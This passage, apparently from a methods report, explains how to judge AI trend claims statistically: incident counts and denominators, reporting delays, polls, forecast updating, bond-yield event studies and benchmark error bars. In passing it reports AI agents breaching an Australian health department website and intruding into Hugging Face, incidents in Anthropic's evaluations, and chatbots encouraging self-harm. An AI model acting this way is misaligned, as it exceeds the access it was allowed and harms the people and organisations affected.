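Dividing incident counts by the volume of AI news removes the effect of greater attention, but it also removes real growth, because deployment increases both harm and news. Suppose AI use grew by a factor of 2.5, coverage relative to use grew by a factor of 1.4, and harm per use stayed the same. The number of harms would grow by a factor of 2.5, but the raw count would grow by a factor of 3.5 and the corrected count would not grow at all. The corrected count would be right about harm per use, but only because AI news in this example grows exactly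 in proportion to use and attention. Neither count would show how much the total number of harms had grown.

The share can also change when harm does not. For example, if an investment boom adds 15,000 business stories to the usual 30,000 events in a month, the share falls from 1.1% to 0.7%. A flat share is also weak evidence, because models that wrongly classified a constant 1% of AI news as incidents would produce a constant share even if they never found a real incident.

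A regression can estimate how strongly reports respond to attention, whereas division assumes that they rise in exact proportion:

log(expected reports) = log(exposure) + a + b × log(attention)

Here a sets the baseline rate and b measures the response to attention. If b is 0, attention has no effect, and if b is 1, doubling attention doubles reports. With b at 0.5, a 3.5-fold rise in AI news would explain a rise in reports by a factor of about 1.9 (the square root of 3.5), leaving another factor of 1.9 for changes in exposure and harm. However, b is hard to estimate because attention and use often rise together. A serious accident also prompts news reports and internet searches, so adjusting for searches can remove part of the real increase.

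Abraham and colleagues use a related regression for deepfakes. They measure attention by Google searches for "deepfake" and exposure by the number of stars that eight software projects received on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Raw incident counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series shifts upwards in March 2022. That earlier date needs support from another source, because stars measure interest in a tool more directly than use of it.

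### What surges in particular themes can show

The OECD study found that some themes took up a growing share of coverage, some took up a declining share, and some surged intermittently. The press summaries link the surges to elections, the launch of ChatGPT and wars. Each of these could change both the number of incidents and how much they are reported. Before an election, for example, campaigners may make more deepfakes while reporters look harder for them.

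A theme's share of entries can fall while its number of entries rises, because the total has grown so much. A theme with 20% of the 92 monthly entries in 2022 would have had about 18 a month. If its share fell to 10% of the 324 monthly entries in 2025, it would have about 32, roughly three-quarters more.

Which news outlets a database covers also affects the themes it records. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, analysed articles from six countries and found that social, economic and environmental risks were the most common type overall, but much less prominent in Indian and Israeli outlets. In the United States, right-leaning outlets gave the most prominence to malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones emphasized social, economic and environmental risks. A database that gained or lost access to a group of outlets could therefore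 show a surge in one theme without any change in the world.

### Choosing a denominator closer to the harm

News volume is a poor substitute for exposure, so dividing incident counts by a direct measure of use is better where one exists. Mengesha and colleagues suggest first writing down the question in the form "Among [subjects] that [have some opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [period]?" The middle part identifies the denominator.

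| Denominator | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI news events | Whether incidents take up more of the news about AI | Removes growth in deployment as well as attention |
| Users or conversations | Harm per user or conversation | Companies publish only partial figures |
| Miles driven | Incidents per mile of automated driving | Requires detailed records of deployment |
| Popularity of software tools | Incidents relative to the spread of a tool | Interest in a tool may differ from use |
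| Evaluation runs | Incidents per test | Says little about ordinary use |

The denominator has to cover the people at risk. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that US conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm tripled between 2024 and 2025. Character.AI, a companion chatbot platform popular with teenagers, grew by a factor of only 1.6, from 28 million to 45 million monthly users. If all the harm came from that platform and rose in proportion to its users, dividing by all US chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm would make the harm rate appear to fall by 46%, even though the platform had become no safer.

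The harm and user figures also have to cover the same period. In the same paper's estimates, weekly US chatbot users rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, a factor of seven. An analyst who divided annual harm by users at those two dates would greatly exaggerate any improvement. Annual totals also hide spikes that come and go within a year.

Self-driving cars have unusually good exposure data because California collects records of how many miles companies drive. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents stayed flat while incidents per million miles fell, and attributed the incidents to growing deployment rather than increasing risk. But the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data do not establish that the cars became safer per mile.

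Counts of deliberate attacks are even harder to correct, because nobody knows how often criminals try to use AI, and failed attempts rarely become public. Mengesha and colleagues applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could not classify the trend in either.

### Merging duplicates and weighting by severity

Removing duplicates can change a result more than any choice of denominator. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, almost a tenfold rise. After they merged repeated reports and removed articles about general patterns, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

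Duplicates are more common when a story gets heavy coverage, so reducing every count by the same percentage will not remove them. The analyst has to match entries by the date and place of the event, the AI system and the people harmed. Combining databases creates more duplicates because different databases may record related events separately, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* points out.

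Weighting incidents by severity keeps a rise in minor stories from looking like a rise in serious harm. Suppose one month has 1 death, 9 non-physical harms and 20 hazards, and the next has 1 death, 14 non-physical harms and 45 hazards. The number of entries doubles from 30 to 60. If a death counts as 100, a non-physical harm as 1 and a hazard as 0, the weighted total rises only from 109 to 114.

Choosing the weights is a value judgement, and heavy weights make the total more sensitive to chance. One more death in the second month would raise the total to 214. The severity labels can also be wrong. Booth describes a tool that uses a language model to classify AIID incidents by type of harm and severity, but its developers had not fully validated it. A careful analyst reports deaths separately and tries several sets of weights.

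### Checking for a change of method

The OECD changed its monitor's method in November 2024, between the 2022 and 2025 figures. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the earlier system, which looked for sentences linking two named things, such as a company and its product, to an AI incident. On test examples, 89% of the sentences it accepted were correct, and it found 90% of those it should have. It was much less reliable at identifying the type of harm, where both figures were 57%. The current system uses different models and a newer definition of an incident.

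The OECD is re-annotating the older entries with the new method, which should make the series comparable across years once finished. Until then, an analyst can run both methods on the same months and compare the counts. If the new method yields 150 entries and the old one 100, dividing the 2025 figure by 1.5 gives 216, and growth since 2022 falls from a factor of 3.5 to 2.3.

Re-annotation can also make the running total misleading. The OECD's total rose from about 18,857 entries in early November 2026 to about 19,533 around the start of December, or roughly 27 a day, compared with an average of about 11 a day in 2025. New incidents may have become much more common, but some of the increase could be older events that the new method added. Counting entries by the date of the event would help separate these older events from new ones.

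### Comparing with sources that do not depend on journalists

News affects both of these databases, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with a source that does not use news. Abraham and colleagues ran the same search for sudden changes on AIID's self-driving incidents and on California's mandatory collision reports. The search found three changes in the AIID series and five in the state's, but only two dates matched. An analyst using AIID alone would have missed three of the changes in the collision reports and seen one that did not appear there.

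Comparable sources are rare. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act require reports only for certain systems or serious events, and Mengesha and colleagues note that none requires the reports to be public. MITRE, a US non-profit, collects AI incidents from companies confidentially. Confidentiality may encourage companies to be honest, but it doesn't help outsiders check a trend.

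Figures from AI companies don't depend on what journalists choose to cover, but they do depend on the companies' own choices. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that the number of accounts Anthropic bans partly reflects how much it invests in detection. New reporting laws can also raise the number of known incidents. After an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website, Australia announced a regulator that will require companies to report incidents quickly.

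### Dating incidents by when they happened

An incident can enter a database long after it happened. Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents, whereas the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. On November 9, 2026, the OECD monitor listed four cases of South Korean students cheating with AI glasses, although, according to its summary, they dated from 2023. Counting them by entry date would add to a rise in 2026.

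The AI-agent intrusions of 2026 show why this matters for judging capability.

| Incidents | When they happened | When they appeared in the public record |
|---|---|---|
| Three incidents in Anthropic's evaluations | April at the earliest | July, after Anthropic's review |
| OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian health department website | June | In the OECD monitor under November 10 |
| OpenAI models' intrusion into Hugging Face | July | July |

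Four of these five incidents appeared in the record in July, and none appeared in April, May or June. Someone might therefore attribute the cluster to a model released at the start of July. But at least one incident occurred in April and another in June, before such a model was available. The Australian entry is further from its true date because the November news was the government's announcement of a regulator, five months after the breach.

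The wider record also suggests that the problem began before July. In its roundup for February to April, AIID had already described "a pronounced cluster of agentic AI incidents". That roundup included older cases, so it does not show when the problem began either, but it makes a sudden change in July less likely.

Unlike most incident counts, Anthropic's review has a known amount of exposure, 141,006 runs. It found three incidents, or about 2 per 100,000 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 6 if the incidents were independent. This rate would be comparable with one from another review only if the tests and safeguards were similar.

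Counting incidents by the date they occurred makes the most recent months look safer than they were, because many of their incidents are not yet public. Abraham and colleagues adjust for this with nowcasting, which uses past reporting delays to estimate how many reports are still to come. If 60% of incidents usually become public within two months, and 12 are known from two months ago, the estimated total is 20. The estimate will be wrong if delays change. After a widely reported intrusion, for example, companies may search their records and publish what they find much sooner. If 90% of incidents now become public within two months, the estimate should be about 13, but the old correction would still give 20, making faster disclosure look like a surge in harm.

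## Reading polls, forecasts and bond markets after a model release

Polls, forecasts and market prices react faster than incident databases. Within weeks of a model release, an analyst can see whether the public is more worried, whether forecasters expect human-level AI sooner and whether bond yields have moved. These all reflect what people believe, so the analyst has to establish that beliefs changed before asking whether the new model gave people a good reason to change them.

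### A six-point rise in a poll

The polling company YouGov (2025) reported that the share of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. The June sample had 1,112 people. If the March sample was about the same size, the standard error of the change is:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.37 × 0.63/1,100 + 0.43 × 0.57/1,100) ≈ 2.1 percentage points

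A rise of six points is 2.9 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. But the formula assumes that every answer counts equally, and pollsters give some answers more weight so that the sample matches the population in age, education and past votes. Weighting multiplies the variance of the estimate by a factor called the design effect, so the standard error grows by the square root of that factor. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 US adults, gives a design effect of 1.68, which raises its margin of error from 2.7 points to 3.5.

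YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for June, but a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.9. The implied design effect is (4/2.9)², or about 1.9, and the standard error of the change becomes about 2.8 points. The rise is 2.1 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from less than one point to almost twelve. Rounding adds a little more uncertainty, because the unrounded figures behind 37% and 43% could be five to seven points apart.

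An earlier wave makes the rise more convincing. MarketingProfs reports that YouGov found 36% concerned in a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024. Averaging the two earlier waves gives a steadier baseline of 36.5%, and the June figure is about 2.6 standard errors above it. Concern probably rose, though how much is very uncertain.

Other answers from June add less support than they seem to. The shares of people who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and fewer face-to-face interactions each rose five points from March. But the same 1,112 people answered all of these questions, so if YouGov happened to recruit too many worried people in June, all of these figures would rise.

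### Wording, question order and later waves

In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults about AI ending the human race, and 46% were concerned. Critics objected that the preceding question had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov then surveyed 1,000 adult citizens, but moved the question later, added eight other possible causes of extinction, and let respondents call extinction by AI impossible. Again, 46% were concerned. With a sample of 1,000, this doesn't rule out that these changes had an effect of a few points, but it makes a large effect unlikely.

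The same survey randomly assigned people to three versions of a question about pausing some AI development. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with a mention of the open letter that called for a pause, and 60% with arguments from both sides. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But only about 333 people saw each version, so the standard error of the difference between two versions is almost 4 points even before weighting, and the experiment could easily have missed a five-point effect.

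Naming a danger can also increase concern about it. In that survey, 43% were concerned about the human race ending for any reason, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned.

Differences between pollsters are much larger. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll from around the start of June 2026 in which 27% of registered voters said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. In mid-September, a survey for Politico found that 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. If these figures were plotted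 on one chart, much of the apparent surge in fear would come from the change in wording from "likely" to "moderate risk" to "concerned".

The September polls also took place during heavy coverage of warnings from current and former Anthropic employees. Repeating them later with the same wording would show whether concern stays high or fades with the coverage. Larger samples would also help to measure any change. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) surveyed 2,051 adults with a margin of error of 2.5 points, and two polls with that margin would measure a change with a standard error of about 1.8 points. But most surveys of opinion on AI provide only a single snapshot, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*

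In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it had gone from 45% to 44%. If each sample contained about 300 liberals and had a design effect of 1.9, the liberal increase would be about 3.5 standard errors. Liberals and conservatives have access to the same models, so a rise in only one group suggests that politics or news sources affected how people interpreted events. Later that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a similar divide on a different question, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious.

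Even a real change in opinion is not evidence of a change in capability. Concern about extinction fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, while AI companies released a series of more capable models. Different fears can also move in opposite directions. The share of American workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, around the time concern about extinction was rising.

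### Why a good forecast should not move predictably

Forecasters usually follow AI more closely than the public does, and their predictions are easier to check because a rational forecast already includes everything the forecaster expects to learn. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% probability and thinks there is an even chance that next month's model release will raise this to 30%. Otherwise, the release must lower it to 10%, because the average of the possible new forecasts has to equal the current one. If every plausible release would raise the forecast, the forecaster should raise it now.

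A forecast that jumps after every release and then falls back breaks this rule, because anyone who noticed the pattern could predict the fall. A single jump does not break it, and it is hard to decide how much movement is too much.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, compare movement with learning. For a sequence of probabilities π₀, π₁, … π_T, they define:

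movement = Σ(πₜ₊₁ − πₜ)²

uncertainty at time t = πₜ(1 − πₜ)

Uncertainty is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. In other words, people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be getting closer to an answer. The proof takes one line of algebra. Over a single step, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals:

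(2πₜ − 1)(πₜ − πₜ₊₁)

Given the current forecast πₜ, the first bracket is fixed and the second has an expected value of zero, because the average next forecast equals the current one. The expected difference is zero at every step, so the expected sum is also zero.

Take a forecast that goes 0.20, 0.35, 0.22, 0.30, 0.21 over four months with two heavily covered releases:

| Step | Change | Squared change |
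|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.35 | +0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 0.35 to 0.22 | −0.13 | 0.0169 |
| 0.22 to 0.30 | +0.08 | 0.0064 |
| 0.30 to 0.21 | −0.09 | 0.0081 |
| Total | +0.01 | 0.0539 |

The forecaster's uncertainty rose by 0.0059, from 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 to 0.21 × 0.79 = 0.1659. The forecast moved by 0.0539, so the excess movement is 0.0539 + 0.0059, or about 0.06, compared with an expected value of zero.

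A single path like this is almost no evidence of overreaction to news, even though it looks like overreaction. If the event then doesn't happen, the forecast drops from 0.21 to 0, which adds 0.0441 and brings total movement to 0.098. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% and eventually learns the answer moves by 0.16 on average, so this forecaster would have moved less than average. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a path that starts at 20% would need movement of about 2.2 to count on its own as evidence of irrationality at the 5% level, which is about forty times the movement before the final drop.

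With many paths, an analyst can test whether the average excess differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin advise doing so only when total movement across the data is at least 3, which would take about 56 paths like this one. They applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. These people's forecasts moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified, and those whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others. In sports markets on the betting exchange Betfair, movement and uncertainty reduction were almost equal, excluding very rapid price changes. Some excess movement is therefore normal in individual forecasts, even on subjects unrelated to AI.

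The test checks for a tendency to return to 50%, but fading news produces a slightly different pattern. In the example, a fall follows every rise. A test for negative autocorrelation, which checks whether each change tends to reverse the last, is probably better at detecting this, as Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, a rumour about an unreleased model will move their forecasts too much and a decisive test result will move them too little. The size of a jump in a forecast is therefore a poor guide to the size of the change in capability.

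### When Metaculus dates move

The best-known AI forecasts are dates rather than probabilities. Metaculus, a website where volunteers make predictions, combines their answers into a median arrival date for each of several kinds of general AI. One of these dates moved from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 in October 2021, then moved earlier again in 2022. AI systems did not get worse between August 2020 and October 2021. A forecast date can move later because capability rose more slowly than forecasters expected.

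An analyst cannot apply Augenblick and Rabin's test to such a swing using the dates alone. They prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be likely for some rational forecaster. A jump of fifteen years is remarkable if people were sure of the date to within five years, but much less so if they thought it could fall anywhere from next year to the next century. For an expected value, movement should on average equal the reduction in variance, so the analyst needs to know how uncertain the forecasters were. The rule applies to means, but Metaculus reports a median, which can move predictably even for a rational forecaster.

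The passage of time also affects forecast dates. In a copy from the end of August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 19 April 2027. The median was 17 October 2027 two months later, and 23 August 2028 in late July 2026. Over eleven months, it moved sixteen months later while benchmark scores kept rising. This shift does not by itself show that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI progress.

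A rough estimate from the quartiles suggests that forecasters had learned something that made them more optimistic about progress, and that the median date moved later only because the system had not yet arrived. In August 2025 the forecast gave a 25% probability to arrival before 9 January 2026, and another 25% to arrival between then and April 2027. By late July 2026 the system had not arrived, which ruled out about 36% of the original probability. If the remaining 64% had kept its shape, the new median would have been around the middle of 2029, based on straight-line interpolation between the quartiles. The actual median was almost a year earlier.

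The estimate depends on the interpolation and on whether Metaculus users keep their forecasts up to date, so it does not establish that opinion became more optimistic. It does show that the old date is the wrong comparison. An analyst should compare the new date with the one the old forecast would now imply, given that the event has not happened.

How much a forecast moves after a release also depends on the criteria for deciding when the event has happened. Another Metaculus question, about the "first general AI system", requires a single system to pass a demanding Turing test, do well on knowledge tests and have general robotic abilities. A cached copy at Longterm Wiki shows a median of September 2032 in March 2026, several years after the date for weakly general AI. A model that made a huge advance in software engineering might barely affect this date if forecasters expect robotics to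 take longest. Forecasters also consider events outside AI laboratories. Users of the weakly general AI question have listed a war over Taiwan and export controls on chips among the factors that could change its date.

The median can also move even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose five forecasters predict 2028, 2030, 2032, 2034 and 2040, for a median of 2032. If a widely covered release then attracts two newcomers who predict 2027 and 2029, the median becomes 2030. The weakly general AI question gained over a hundred forecasters between August 2025 and July 2026, so newcomers could have shifted its median somewhat. An analyst with access to individual forecasts can avoid this problem by tracking only the people who answered both before and after the release.

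### How an event study works

Financial markets offer daily data, but they respond to far more than AI. An event study deals with this by comparing price movements around many chosen dates with those at other times. Other news should affect both sets of dates about equally, unless it systematically coincides with the events.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025, revised July 2026) applied this method to US government bonds in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* They chose bonds because share prices reflect expected profits as well as the value people place on future money, which makes them harder to interpret. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it pays out. In standard economic models, yields rise when people have less reason to save, either because they expect to be much richer or because they think they may not live to spend their savings.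 Both an economic boom and a serious risk of human extinction should therefore raise yields, while greater uncertainty about future income should lower them.

The study covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Sixteen of the dates are in 2025, and windows of 30 trading days on either side of each release overlap heavily. Andrews and Farboodi therefore estimated a regression on daily changes in yields:

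Δyₜ = Σ_τ Σ_j αⱼ·1{t = τ + j} + εₜ

Here τ is a release date and j counts trading days from the release. The indicator 1{t = τ + j} equals 1 when day t is j days from release τ, and αⱼ is the average change in yield on such a day. If a day is in two windows, the regression models the change in yield as the sum of both effects. The sum of the αⱼ is the total change over the window.

They used two main tests to check whether the result was larger than chance would produce. For the permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of random placebo dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and repeated the regression for each set. If 100 of the 5,000 produced a fall at least as large as the real one, the p-value would be about 0.04, after doubling to allow for equally large rises. This test assumes that release dates are effectively random within a year, which might not be true if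 companies rush to answer each other's releases. The time-shift test avoids that assumption by keeping the pattern of release dates and sliding the yield series up to 199 trading days in either direction, but it assumes that yields behave similarly throughout the period. It also requires data well beyond the last release, so they left out releases after early July 2025.

### What happened to bond yields

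Yields fell around the releases, by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before release. Early access may explain some of this, as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. An unrelated cause that tended to come shortly before releases would also produce an early fall.

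Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases according to whether Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system moved earlier or later in the surrounding weeks. The p-values below are corrected for testing many bonds at once.

| Releases | Trading days on each side | Permutation test | Time-shift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 15 | 0.039 | 0.080 |
| All 30 | 30 | 0.132 | 0.150 |
| 17 where the Metaculus date moved earlier | 15 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
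| 17 where the Metaculus date moved earlier | 30 | 0.040 | 0.120 |
| 13 where the Metaculus date moved later | 15 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| 13 where the Metaculus date moved later | 30 | 0.744 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, the result is significant at the usual 5% level only over the shorter window, and only with the permutation test. The evidence is stronger for the 17 releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. A further test supports a link between forecasts and yields, which is needed because a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. Over the shorter window, releases that moved the Metaculus date further forward tended to have larger falls in yields (corrected p = 0.003). Over the longer window, that link was not significant (p = 0.441).

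The falls in yields around the 17 releases held up under several checks. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank four days before the release of GPT-4 could have lowered yields by itself, but the results remained similar when any single release was excluded. Excluding certain pairs or trios did make them statistically insignificant. Adjusting for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of economic news did not change the direction of the results. When Andrews and Farboodi drew placebo dates from central bank meetings, technology conferences or economic announcements, the falls in long-term yields around the releases were still unusual by comparison.

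The window ends at six weeks, so the study cannot show whether the falls were permanent or just slow to fade. Yields on investment-grade corporate bonds behaved much like those on government bonds. They fell around the 17 releases, although the fall was statistically significant only in parts of the window, and changed little around the other 13. But the share price of Nvidia, which makes chips for several of these companies, mostly followed its usual pattern around both groups of releases, as did the S&P 500.

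### Open models and rival explanations

The result depends on which releases are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended an earlier version of the study to 47 models, including 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Fifteen trading days after a release, 30-year yields were 13 to 18 basis points lower if the model was closed and 11 to 15 basis points higher if it was open-weight. With both groups combined, the effect was close to zero.

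This is a problem for using bond yields to measure AI capability, because open and closed models use similar technology and Metaculus dates shifted in similar ways around both. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in yields based on a model's performance, how close it was to the best available model, or whether the Metaculus date moved earlier or later. The finding about Metaculus dates conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result, although Björkegren used a different set of releases.

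The open-weight result also has weaknesses. In some checks, the rise in yields was hard to distinguish from the general trend, though the gap between open and closed releases was more robust. Björkegren also tried several ways of dividing the models, which makes a chance difference more likely. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, which mostly publish open-weight models, the overall pattern of their results held but became less significant.

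Even if the fall around closed releases is real, its meaning is unclear. Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model implies that each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, these add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points. Andrews and Farboodi consider the figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. Signs of faster AI progress are also an odd reason for investors to expect less growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome.

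Other explanations are compatible with investors being optimistic about AI. If the profits go mainly to shareholders, households that rely on wages and safe bonds may expect to be poorer and want to save more. Wealthy shareholders may also save much of their gains, which increases demand for bonds. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its debt safer, but then the cost of insuring against a US default should have fallen, and it showed no clear pattern around the releases. For open-weight models, Björkegren suggests that more companies may borrow to build their own systems, which would push yields up. These explanations all depend on who benefits from AI and how they use the money, so the same gain in capability could move yields in either direction.

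### Changed beliefs and correct beliefs

Bond yields and Metaculus dates can show that informed people changed their minds around a release. Such a change is useful evidence that the release contained news, particularly if it came before most press coverage and remained afterward. However, investors and forecasters see many of the same demonstrations, company announcements and test results. If they all react to an exaggerated benchmark score, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the score.

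Forecasts can also stop responding to new information. Andrews and Farboodi examined a separate Metaculus question on whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040. Its probability had passed 95% by autumn 2023, so later models could barely raise it, however capable they were.

Only outcomes can show whether forecasters were right. An analyst can score a forecast about next year's benchmark results within a year, and a forecaster's record on many such questions gives some reason to trust or distrust their next forecast. More general questions about AI may stay open for years. Bond yields can't be scored this way, because a bond pays the same amount whether or not investors were right about AI.

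## Testing whether a score difference exceeds chance

Forecasts and market prices often rest on beliefs that start with a benchmark score, so one lucky score can mislead forecasters and investors at the same time. In the invented coding test, the new model solves 74% of 500 tasks and its predecessor solves 70%. Whether chance could explain the four-point difference depends on details missing from a headline, such as which tasks each model solved, how many times the tester ran each model and how many other comparisons the tester made.

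### Comparing two models task by task

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought standard methods from other experimental sciences to language-model tests. Miller also treats the questions as a sample from a wider universe, so the standard error is again the standard deviation divided by √n. With sᵢ as the score on question i and s̄ as the average over n questions, that is:

SE = √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1)] / √n

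When models A and B answer separate sets of questions, their errors combine like those of two separate polls:

SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

The older model's standard error is 2.05 points and the newer one's is 1.96, so the standard error of the gap is 2.84. The four-point gap is 1.4 standard errors. The scores of two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 16% of the time.

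But both models attempted the same 500 tasks, and the separate totals hide how their results line up. Suppose they line up like this:

| | Older model solves | Older model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Newer model solves | 325 | 45 |
| Newer model fails | 25 | 105 |

A paired comparison works with the difference on each task, dᵢ, which is 1 on the 45 tasks that only the newer model solved, −1 on the 25 that only the older one solved, and 0 on the other 430. Miller puts these differences into the same formula:

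SE of the paired gap = √[Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1)] / √n

This gives a standard error of 1.66 points, so the gap is now 2.4 standard errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 7.3 points. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 2% of the time.

Pairing helps because some of the chance error comes from drawing an easy or hard set of tasks, which raises or lowers both scores. The more the models tend to solve and fail the same tasks, the more of this error cancels. In the table, the correlation between their results is 0.66. If their successes had been unrelated, the newer model would have solved about 111 tasks that the older one failed, the older would have solved about 91 that the newer one failed, and the paired gap would have been 1.4 standard errors, the same as without pairing.

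Developers often publish only totals, so outsiders cannot build this table. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired gap is about the same as that of one model's score. Miller's formulas give the same result if the correlation is 0.5. The standard error of the gap on the coding test would then be about 2.0 points, making the gap about two standard errors, which is borderline.

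### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each question is a separate draw. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage or by translating one question into several languages. A model that misreads the passage may then get all of its questions wrong. Miller's clustered standard error adds a term for questions i and j that belong to the same group c:

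SE clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)]

When scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model's score was three times the simple one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger.

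For a paired comparison, the analyst replaces the scores with the differences dᵢ. Suppose the 500 coding tasks come from 100 software projects with five tasks each, and the differences within a project have a correlation of 0.2. The standard error then grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.2), or 1.34, to 2.2 points. The gap is now 1.8 standard errors, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

### The smallest difference a test can detect

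Before running a test, an analyst can work out whether it is large enough to be worth running. Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. For 80% power at the 5% significance level:

smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance, and the 0.84 puts the expected result far enough above it that 80% of results pass. Without clustering, the coding test can detect a difference of 2.8 × 1.66, or about 4.7 points, with 80% power. If the new model really is four points better, the test has only a two-in-three chance of detecting it. Detecting four points with 80% power would take about 680 tasks, and detecting two points about 2,700. In Miller's example, detecting three points takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

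Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. On this coding test, a gap has to be at least 3.3 points to be significant. If the true gap is two points, about one comparison in five will find a significant improvement, and nearly every one of those will overstate the gap by more than half.

### Luck in the run and luck in the questions

A model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much this changes scores by running 12 agents ten times each on the real software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The agents combined three models, two harnesses and two temperatures (the temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words). An agent's score had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points from run to run, with a median of 1.5, which led to gaps of 2.2 to 6.0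 points between best and worst runs. At the median standard deviation, two runs of the same agent would differ by three points or more about 16% of the time.

Small differences early in a run can determine its outcome. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and inserted its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the problem. The temperature was zero, which should make a model choose the same words each time, but rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause variation.

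Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. It didn't reduce the variation between runs in this experiment, and with one harness it cut DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller also advises against it because it changes the behaviour under test and can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which repeated runs cannot remove. For multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, Miller suggests scoring the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, which removes sampling noise.

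Scores on single tasks vary far more than averages. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports a task where the same model scored anywhere from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, although the software started in an identical state each time. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of a coding agent whose average score was 17.9%, with a standard deviation of only 0.49 points, yet the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. Checking a headline about a model completing one alarming task for the first time therefore requires repeated attempts by both the new model and the old one.

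Miller separates the two sources of chance error in an average score as follows, where K is the number of runs per question:

variance of the average = (variance between questions + variance between runs / K) / n

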